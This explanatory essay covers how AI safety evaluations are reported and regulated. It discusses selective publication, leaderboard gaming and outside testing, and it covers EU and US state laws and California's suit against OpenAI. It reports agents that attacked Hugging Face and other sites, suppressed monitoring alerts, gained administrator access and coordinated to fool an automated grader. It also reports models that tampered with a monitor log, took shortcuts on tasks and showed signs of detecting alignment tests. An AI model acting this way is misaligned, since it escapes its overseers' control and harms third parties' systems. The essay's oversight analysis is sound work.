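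Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators rotate between assignments, wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, and disclose their conflicts of interest. These measures reduce the effects of friendship and career hopes, but an evaluation company could adopt them all and still depend on a few vendors for its work. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to be sure of keeping their access whatever they find. A vendor could move towards this by committing to let the same evaluator test its next several models.

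Until vendors make such commitments, readers should give more weight to criticism than to praise from evaluators who depend on the vendor, because those evaluators have a reason to leave criticism out.

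## Reading a published report: what selective publication leaves out

Most readers know a test only through what the vendor and the evaluator release. Selective publication means releasing only some of the results. A report can mislead even when every number in it is correct, if the vendor or evaluator leaves out a model version that failed, a run that went badly or the conditions of the test.

### What a missing report suggests

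The numbers in this example are invented. Testers examine 1,000 models, of which 300 (30%) have a serious flaw. They find the flaw in 60% of the flawed models and never report one that isn't there. Vendors publish 95% of the results that show no flaw and 50% of those that show one.

| | Models | Report published | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the testers found the flaw | 180 | 90 | 90 |
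| Flawed, but the testers missed it | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Sound | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 869 | 131 |

Testers found a flaw in 18% of the models, but only about 10% of the published reports (90 of 869) describe one. Of the 131 models without a published report, 96 (73%) are flawed.

A single clean report is as reliable here as it would be if vendors published everything. Of the 779 models with a published clean report, 114 (about 15%) have a flaw the testers missed. The share is the same among all 820 clean results, because vendors deciding whether to publish a clean result don't know whether the testers missed something. Fuller publication would correct the overall count of flaws, but making clean reports more reliable would require better testing.

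The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Published reports that describe a flaw | Flawed, if there is no report | Flawed, if the report is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 73% | 15% |
| Vendors publish 95% of bad results too | 18% | 30% | 15% |
| Vendors publish only 60% of clean results | 15% | 33% | 15% |
| Testers find 90% of flaws | 16% | 80% | 4% |
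| Nobody tests half of the models | 10% | 35% | 15% |

The 73% depends mainly on the assumptions that someone tested every model and that vendors almost always publish good news. If a vendor often publishes nothing, a missing report is weak evidence of a flaw. Readers have a much better reason to ask why a result is missing when the vendor reported the same test for its last five models.

A missing report may also just be late. If vendors in the original example hold back half of the 90 bad reports until a month after launch, only about 5% of the reports available on launch day describe a flaw, and a model without a report has an 80% chance of being flawed. Customers who choose a model that week base their decision on the most favorable set of results.

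### Publishing the best of several versions

A vendor can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some vendors had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 such versions from Meta, before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 with the site's separate ranking for image tasks included. The paper found no private versions from academic laboratories.

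Chance affects every score, because each version meets a limited number of voters. If a vendor tests N versions with scores s_1 to s_N and publishes the highest, the expected result is too high:

E[max(s_1, ..., s_N)] > E[s_k], for N ≥ 2

To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In each case, a vendor free to choose could have published the higher score.

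LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but a vendor who publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimates this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink to zero as new votes arrive. It also says that any vendor may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024. If a vendor had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the vendor's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

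Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. LMArena's criticism of the simulations is fair when it comes to the size of the advantage, because the researchers chose how widely the simulated versions would vary. But its remedy only removes the luck from the winning score. Willison objected that the operators' first reply did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped the public judge how well vendors build useful models. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to cap private versions, for example at three per vendor at a time. They accept that vendors have valid reasons to test privately before a release.

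Chatbot Arena measures what people prefer, not safety, but choosing the best-scoring version would distort a safety score in the same way. Suppose a vendor has ten versions of a model, and each gives a harmful answer to 10% of a certain kind of request. The vendor tests each version on 100 requests and releases the one with the fewest failures. By luck alone, that version will show a failure rate of about 6% on average. If the vendor tests it again on 100 new requests, the expected rate is 10%. Readers should therefore look for a test that the vendor ran after choosing the version.

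### Choosing the questions and the runs

The choice of test questions can make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that some of its safety tests draw on cases its existing models handled badly. For one set of jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote the prompts with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores on this set are therefore expected.

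In a hypothetical example of this effect, two models are equally safe, and each fails on its own random 5% of requests. A vendor collects 100 requests on which the older model failed and gives them to the newer one, which fails on about five. The newer model appears to have fixed 95% of the problem, although it is no safer. Real models share many weaknesses, so the distortion is usually smaller. A fairer comparison would use requests chosen without regard to how the older model handled them.

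A success rate for single attempts can also understate the risk from an attacker who tries repeatedly. According to OpenAI, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt-injection attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI averaged these figures over single queries. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them against Astra would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks in long conversations, OpenAI reports how often the model withstands every one of a given number of attempts, which is more useful.

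Readers can often find missing tests by comparing a system card with the vendor's previous one. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from Astra's card and explained that recent models score near the top on them, which is a good reason. Six days after publication, to reduce confusion, it also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded. The card's change log records the removal, but the current version doesn't include the chart, so anyone who relies on a system card should save a dated copy.

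Leaving out runs can make a result more accurate. For example, METR found that GPT-5.4 had passed some of its software tasks by exploiting shortcuts. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that the model could handle tasks about 13 hours long, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those passes. Readers can judge such a correction only if the evaluator gives both figures and explains which runs it disqualified.

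Anthropic made a smaller correction to its card for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran the problems again. The model still solved eight of them, and its multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. However, Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so a reader who compares it with the others is comparing a checked score with unchecked ones.

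### Results before and after mitigation

A report may describe a model only with its safeguards, or only without them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that vendors should publish evaluations of both versions. Its "pre-mitigation" version is in effect a helpful-only model, and its "post-mitigation" version has refusal training, filters or both. The table summarizes the four possible combinations and what the paper concludes from each.

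| Before mitigation | After mitigation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Little risk, even if someone gets round the safeguards |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | Perhaps safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Perhaps safe as a hosted model, if the vendor protects the weights and keeps testing the safeguards |
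| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Not ready for any release |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models that are now well out of date. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had similar knowledge of hazardous chemistry, each answering 70–75% of questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have treated the two alike. The test was rough because it used only 39 dangerous requests. The researchers also had no pre-mitigation versions of the models, so they estimated knowledge from multiple-choice questions mild enough for the released models to answer.

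In early 2025, few vendors published test results from both before and after mitigation. Bowen and colleagues found detailed comparisons in OpenAI's system card for o1. Google reported dangerous-capability results only for the mitigated version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models without defining the term. Meta reported in one sentence that its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers had detected no "meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for V3.

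OpenAI's card for Astra shows why readers have to check the test conditions for each table. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests without the product's safeguards, but it ran its tests for teenage users with the under-18 protections on. Even the results "without safeguards" come from a model trained to refuse, so they are not pre-mitigation results as Bowen and colleagues use the term. Subtracting one table's results from another's does not measure how much the filters contribute.

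Bowen and colleagues argue that the refusal rate matters even if the bare model can't help build a weapon, because it shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. They acknowledge that creating a version that refuses nothing adds a security risk, and that their proposal deals with misuse and does little to expose a model that deceives its testers. Still, publishing both the refusal rate and the bare model's results would prevent the most common misreading, which is to mistake a well-guarded model for a harmless one.

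### Outside tests in the system cards of 2026

Vendors often mention outside tests only in a system card, and a list of respected testers can suggest more scrutiny than took place. The table compares the outside testing of one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, using times from miclchen's list. CAISI is the US government's testing centre.

| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) |
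|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, AISI, Apollo Research | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research |
| Documented time | SecureBio: 8 days | AISI: 3 working days. CAISI: a one-week window. Apollo: less than 12 days |
| Documented access | SecureBio: two pre-release versions. Apollo: the model's reasoning | Apollo: two pre-release versions |
| Outside findings beyond the card | OpenAI links to evaluations by AISI and Apollo | No formal assessment from Apollo |

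The number of testers a vendor names isn't a reliable measure of how much testing was done. OpenAI names five and Anthropic three, with Apollo in both columns, but Apollo decided it couldn't do the necessary work on Claude Opus 4.6 in time. Anthropic's card discloses this, which is more useful to readers than leaving Apollo out. For GPT-5.5, readers can follow the links to look for methods and caveats that a summary omits.

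Outside tests get little space in vendors' system cards. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the cybersecurity evaluations by Irregular, CAISI and AISI start on page 32, and the next subject starts on page 34. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the "External testing" section starts on page 11 and the next chapter on page 12. Outside results can also appear in the chapters on particular risks, so a short section doesn't prove that little testing took place.

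A short summary can omit a finding that changes the meaning of a result. For example, a vendor's one-line summary of Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 could report the model's 100% score on two sets of questions but leave out the signs that it had detected a test of its alignment. OpenAI published both findings in its guidance for evaluators.

The opening summary is selective too. In the seven safety points at the start of Astra's card, OpenAI mentions external jailbreak testing but names no outside tester. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, is named later in the card. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, says the later sections also include findings from AISI and Apollo. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor, but Futurum Group considers the outside results as a whole less than reassuring. Readers of the opening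 summary alone see OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is better aligned, but not these results.

Some cards and reports also disclose that the vendor removed material or had to approve the text. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to an August 2026 risk report with "Redacted" in the file name, so readers know that a fuller version exists. METR opened its report on GPT-5 with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and that this was not true of METR's other published reports.

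Transparency indices, which score vendors on how much they disclose, can help readers spot a vendor that publishes almost nothing, but they are less useful for judging a particular test. An index that asked only whether a vendor describes outside testing would give GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 the same mark, even though one model's testers finished their work and an important tester of the other did not.

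### An American exercise without a published report

Governments also withhold results. In October 2024, researchers spent two days attacking AI products at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says about 40 people took part and found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. It connects the exercise to a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and says the results never became public, reportedly for political reasons.

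The organisers, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that four companies volunteered office software built on generative AI, including tools that make videos or answer questions about documents. The red-teamers came from the 30 best performers in an earlier online exercise with 457 participants. They worked in two teams and looked for failures in six categories of risk.

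Their second task was to judge whether NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI was useful to red-teamers. A full report would therefore have assessed a government document as well as four companies' products. Kennedy and colleagues call the results scientifically significant, but their paper gives no count of failures and refers to the government partner only as "undisclosed".

Customers can't tell from the number 139 alone which products failed, how serious the failures were or whether anyone has fixed them. Other companies that build on similar models can't use it to check their own software, and other governments can't learn from the method.

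The evidence for a political motive is also thin, because The Decoder is repeating what others reported. NIST has published some work from this programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), released that November, covers a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. Its test scenarios were a meal planner, a travel adviser and a guide to television programmes. People searching for the unreleased report could easily mistake this one for it.

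### Good reasons to leave things out

Vendors and evaluators have good reason to withhold test questions they want to reuse and details that would help attackers. Companies that volunteer for an exercise like the one in Arlington may also want to stay anonymous, and fewer would volunteer if organisers named them without consent.

Each of these reasons justifies withholding a particular detail, but seldom the whole finding. A tester who leaves out a working prompt can still report how often it worked and when the vendor fixed the flaw. The organisers in Arlington could likewise have removed the four companies' names to protect them and published the rest.

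Charnock and colleagues list damage to the vendor's reputation among the risks of giving evaluators more access. Vendors understandably worry about this, but readers have no reason to accept it as grounds for withholding findings, since the most embarrassing ones are often those readers most need.

When some details are too dangerous to publish, Bowen and colleagues suggest that vendors give the complete results to a government testing institute, which would write a public summary. At a minimum, they want vendors to say whether a model crossed a set threshold. This reveals very little to attackers, but it hides near misses. With a threshold of 50, a model that scores 49 and a model that scores 5 get the same report. Vendors could add a rough band, such as "within 10 points of the threshold", without revealing anything about the test.

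### Questions to put to a report

OpenAI recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out the result and the checks they made on it. Those items, together with the forms of selection above, lead to these questions:

- **Which version did the evaluator test, and did customers get the same one?** A product name alone doesn't settle this.
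- **How many versions did the vendor test?** If it chose the best of several, look for a fresh test of the winner.
- **Which protections were on?** Refusal training, filters and account bans are separate, and "without safeguards" may mean that only some of them were off.
- **Who chose the questions, and how?** Discount an improvement on questions chosen because an older model failed them.
- **How many attempts were there, and which did the evaluator discard?** By the rule of three, 30 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.
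- **How long did each outside tester have, with what access?** Treat a tester's name without these details as evidence only that she took part.
- **Has the outside tester published her own report, and could the vendor veto it?** If there is one, read it before the vendor's summary.
- **What has disappeared since the vendor's last card, or since this one first came out?** A change log helps, and so does an old copy.
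- **Does each redaction have a reason, and does it affect the conclusions?** A secret method is a better reason than a secret failure rate.
- **If there is no report, did anyone run the test, and does this vendor usually publish such results?** Suspect a hidden failure only if both answers are probably yes.

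## What governments and regulators learn, and what they can demand

Public authorities can learn things about a hosted model that never appear in a published report. The law requires the vendor to disclose some of this, and authorities can also order it to answer questions or ask it for voluntary access. The legal duties mostly produce documents about the vendor's own tests, while government experts who want to test a model themselves still rely largely on the vendor's consent.

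### Four laws and their dates

Two laws on the most capable models, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, were in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties in Illinois start a year later, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
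|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State officials, with oversight by the emergency management agency and attorney general |
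| What officials receive | A full safety report on each model, and serious incidents | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and critical safety incidents | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| What the public receives | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The vendor's safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as California | The same, plus material on the audits |
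| Outside testing or audit | Outside tests under the code, with exceptions | Neither | Neither | Annual audit |

The state laws place their heaviest duties on large developers, which in California and Illinois are companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The European rules depend on the model instead of the company's revenue, and are strictest for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

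### What Europe's code adds to the law

The AI Act requires vendors of systemic-risk models to test them adversarially, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The expectation that people outside the company do the testing comes from the code of practice, not from the Act. Vendors may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance some other way. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

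Under the version of the code that the Commission published in July 2025, signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to define it.

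The code also covers testing after release. Signatories give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They agree not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and not to sue evaluators or ban their accounts for testing in good faith and publishing what they find. A vendor's disclosure policy can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

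These promises resemble the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. But the promises protect evaluators the vendor has accepted under its own criteria, so they apparently don't protect a customer who tests without asking.

The AI Office receives the full safety report, which gives the vendor's results and its reasons for releasing the model. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or the reason no outsider took part. The vendor has to publish a summary only if doing so would help to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

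### What the American states ask for

According to DLA Piper (2026), all three state laws require developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials risk assessments and incident reports. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that in Illinois the transparency report must appear no later than the model and must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. California has a similar rule. A vendor can satisfy it by truthfully stating that no outsider tested the model, so readers would at least learn that outside testing was missing.

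California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports the same five-year rule in Illinois. An attorney general who doubts a redaction can therefore ask to see the removed text during those five years.

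California's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into a company's servers during a test and copies some files, but injures nobody, may not meet any of these definitions.

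California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. Starting in 2027, the state will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents without naming the companies.

Only Illinois requires an independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must commission one every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The law has detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the report.

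The auditor will check whether the developer followed its own published framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this relatively modest, because the auditor doesn't have to evaluate what the model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose one developer's framework promises "outside cybersecurity testing before each major release" and the developer gives testers three days, while a second developer promises 20 days and gives 15. The first passes this part of the audit and the second fails, although its testers had five times as long. The audit will reveal more about developers that make specific promises, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to make vague ones.

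The enforcement rules give outside testers little recourse. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. An evaluator who thinks a transparency report misdescribes her work could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under either law. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, and Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Both provisions are written for employees, so they may not help a contracted evaluator who wants to warn officials despite a non-disclosure agreement.

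### Access by consent

Government institutes have learned far more about how models behave from voluntary testing than they would have learned through the American state laws. In August 2024 the American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Comparable arrangements have let Britain's AISI test models with the filters off, read safety monitors' reasoning and report flaws in time for vendors to fix them, none of which the state laws require.

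The drawback is that a vendor can stop. The White House accord that major AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't prevent this, because it is also nonbinding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

In May 2026, before the European Commission could enforce the EU's AI law, the EU had less access to models than Britain, which had no comparable law. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber and that Anthropic had met officials four or five times about Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesman could not say whether access to Mythos would follow. Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos directly.

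The Commission also had to decide who would use the access. Its spokesman named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a Commission department as candidates, but gave no details of how they would keep the model secure. By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The models Britain didn't receive

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, and that American organisations had received access.

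Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times report, says nobody had confirmed this.

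There is more evidence of government involvement in the second case. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said "They’re American companies" and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had replied to ITPro by the time ITPro published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, so this account rests on Politico's unnamed sources.

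As the official described it, the policy would delay British testing, not end it. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which fits the policy if American testers had finished with the model first. De Zoete stressed that test and said the institute's relationships still gave it access to models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". In December, AISI also published results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was still giving the institute more access than customers get.

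A delay can still deprive the institute of most of a test's value. If American testing takes up the weeks before release, AISI can report a dangerous flaw only after customers have the model. The US government has a reasonable case for going first if a model can find unknown weaknesses in US government networks, and patching them before the model spreads benefits its allies too. This argument supports a head start of fixed length. It is weaker for a model about to go on general sale, because foreign customers will soon be able to use it whether or not their governments have tested it.

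### Europe's information requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026 and first used it later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

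Press reports often merge the two. Arab48, for example, reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq's more precise account doesn't give the number of companies that had to answer the safety questions. The Commission didn't name those companies at first, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

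A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and if its answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. AWP puts the maximum fine for failings such as poor safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, according to etailment.

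The AI Office's powers go well beyond what an evaluator can negotiate. METR had to trust OpenAI's attestations, but the AI Office can ask similar questions and fine a company for incorrect answers. That gives the company a strong reason to check its records before replying, though it could still make an honest mistake.

### California's suit against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, American states began to demand information. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and California followed in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

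On 16 November California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing".

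The count is the most important new fact in the complaint. Much of the rest was already public.

| What the complaint describes | Was it public before the suit? |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face in July | Yes. OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| Access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June | At least partly. Mint mentioned an Australian government site among the reported targets in September |
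| Unauthorised activity on other websites and software platforms | Largely. Outside researchers and OpenAI had reported such incidents |
| Agents that suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI | Yes. OpenAI reported this in early October |
| Agents that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | The complaint counts this among the "known attacks" but doesn't say when it became public |
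| More than 80 losses of control in total | No. NPR reports that the figure exceeds what OpenAI had disclosed or outsiders had found |

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One could be an attack on a hospital's database and another an agent that opened a web page it had been told to avoid. Anthropic said how many test runs it had searched for its own incidents, so readers can work out a rate. Nobody can do that for the 80 cases, or use them to tell which company controls its agents better.

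California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, California obtained the total by subpoena but not the cases that made it up.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July. On 16 September, OpenAI had also announced a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards transparency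 "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. That promise is hard to reconcile with an undisclosed total of more than 80 cases, unless OpenAI was still reviewing them or judged many of them trivial.

The state is seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted each misleading statement, for example. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order would probably matter more than the penalties.

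### Which gaps these powers can close

Officials can do the most about findings that exist but remain unpublished. In the earlier example, checkpoint A, an unreleased version, tampered with its monitor's log. The evaluator's contract kept her from publishing that result, but it allows disclosures required by law, so a subpoena could compel her or the vendor to disclose it.

The AI Office might have a harder time, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and A never went on the market. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Office would have a good argument that A's tampering is relevant to the risk from checkpoint B, the retrained version that did go on the market, but a vendor could contest it.

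In California, the tampering might not count as a critical safety incident, because it happened during a test that may have been designed to provoke it. Large developers also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months, and the tampering could still appear there. An Illinois auditor would learn of it if the vendor's framework promised to record such failures. None of this guarantees that customers would hear about checkpoint A.

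Officials could also answer questions that readers of system cards can't, such as how many versions a vendor tested, which outside tests it left unfinished and what it redacted. The AI Office has already asked about external evaluations. If it published only the number of evaluators and how many days each had, without naming the vendors, outsiders could see whether 20 business days is typical.

Reporting duties can't reveal failures that nobody has found. If an evaluator finds nothing in three days of testing, even complete records will show only that a short test found no failures. Officials who want to know more have to test the model themselves, which requires skilled staff, suitable tools and a legal right to access the model. AISI has the skills but no legal right of access. The Commission has that right but was still building its test environments in September.

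These powers also depend on where a model is offered. A model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at first, may fall outside the AI Act until it reaches the European market. The incident with the Australian government's websites suggests that such a model can still attack a European server.

These rules also leave out many ordinary failures. The state laws concern catastrophic risks, and the code's main categories are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a chatbot gave patients the wrong dose of a common medicine, probably none of the four laws would require a report, though consumer-protection law might apply. Customers and independent testers are still the most likely to find that failure.

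Even when officials learn of a failure, they may have to keep it secret. Confidentiality rules bind the AI Office, and California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Companies have more reason to be frank with a regulator that won't publish their secrets, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act on what it knows. Lawsuits are more open, because complaints and many later filings are public. But a judge can seal sensitive documents, and a settlement could end California's case before OpenAI has to explain the 80 incidents in open court.

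## Evaluators placed inside the companies: the agreements of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators can study training records, monitoring systems and models that no customer can reach. The company still decides what they see, whom they may question and how much of their evidence they can publish, and the terms differ widely between agreements.

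### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood did the work. Their visit to OpenAI's premises at the end of July was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days over three visits.

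*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their hacking test, so that they could fool it.

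On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of a break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. That brought the total to about 1,300.

To check what was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts lacked small pieces, however, so they estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

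The extra transcripts let the investigators correct at least one mistake. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. A report written after the planned two days would probably have misdescribed one of the main organisers.

Even inside the company, the investigators faced some of the same obstacles as customers. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with this work until the company gave them a version without the filters. Their rate limit started at 40 million tokens per minute, the same as the highest standard tier for GPT-6 Astra, and rose to 400 million by the last visit. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits.

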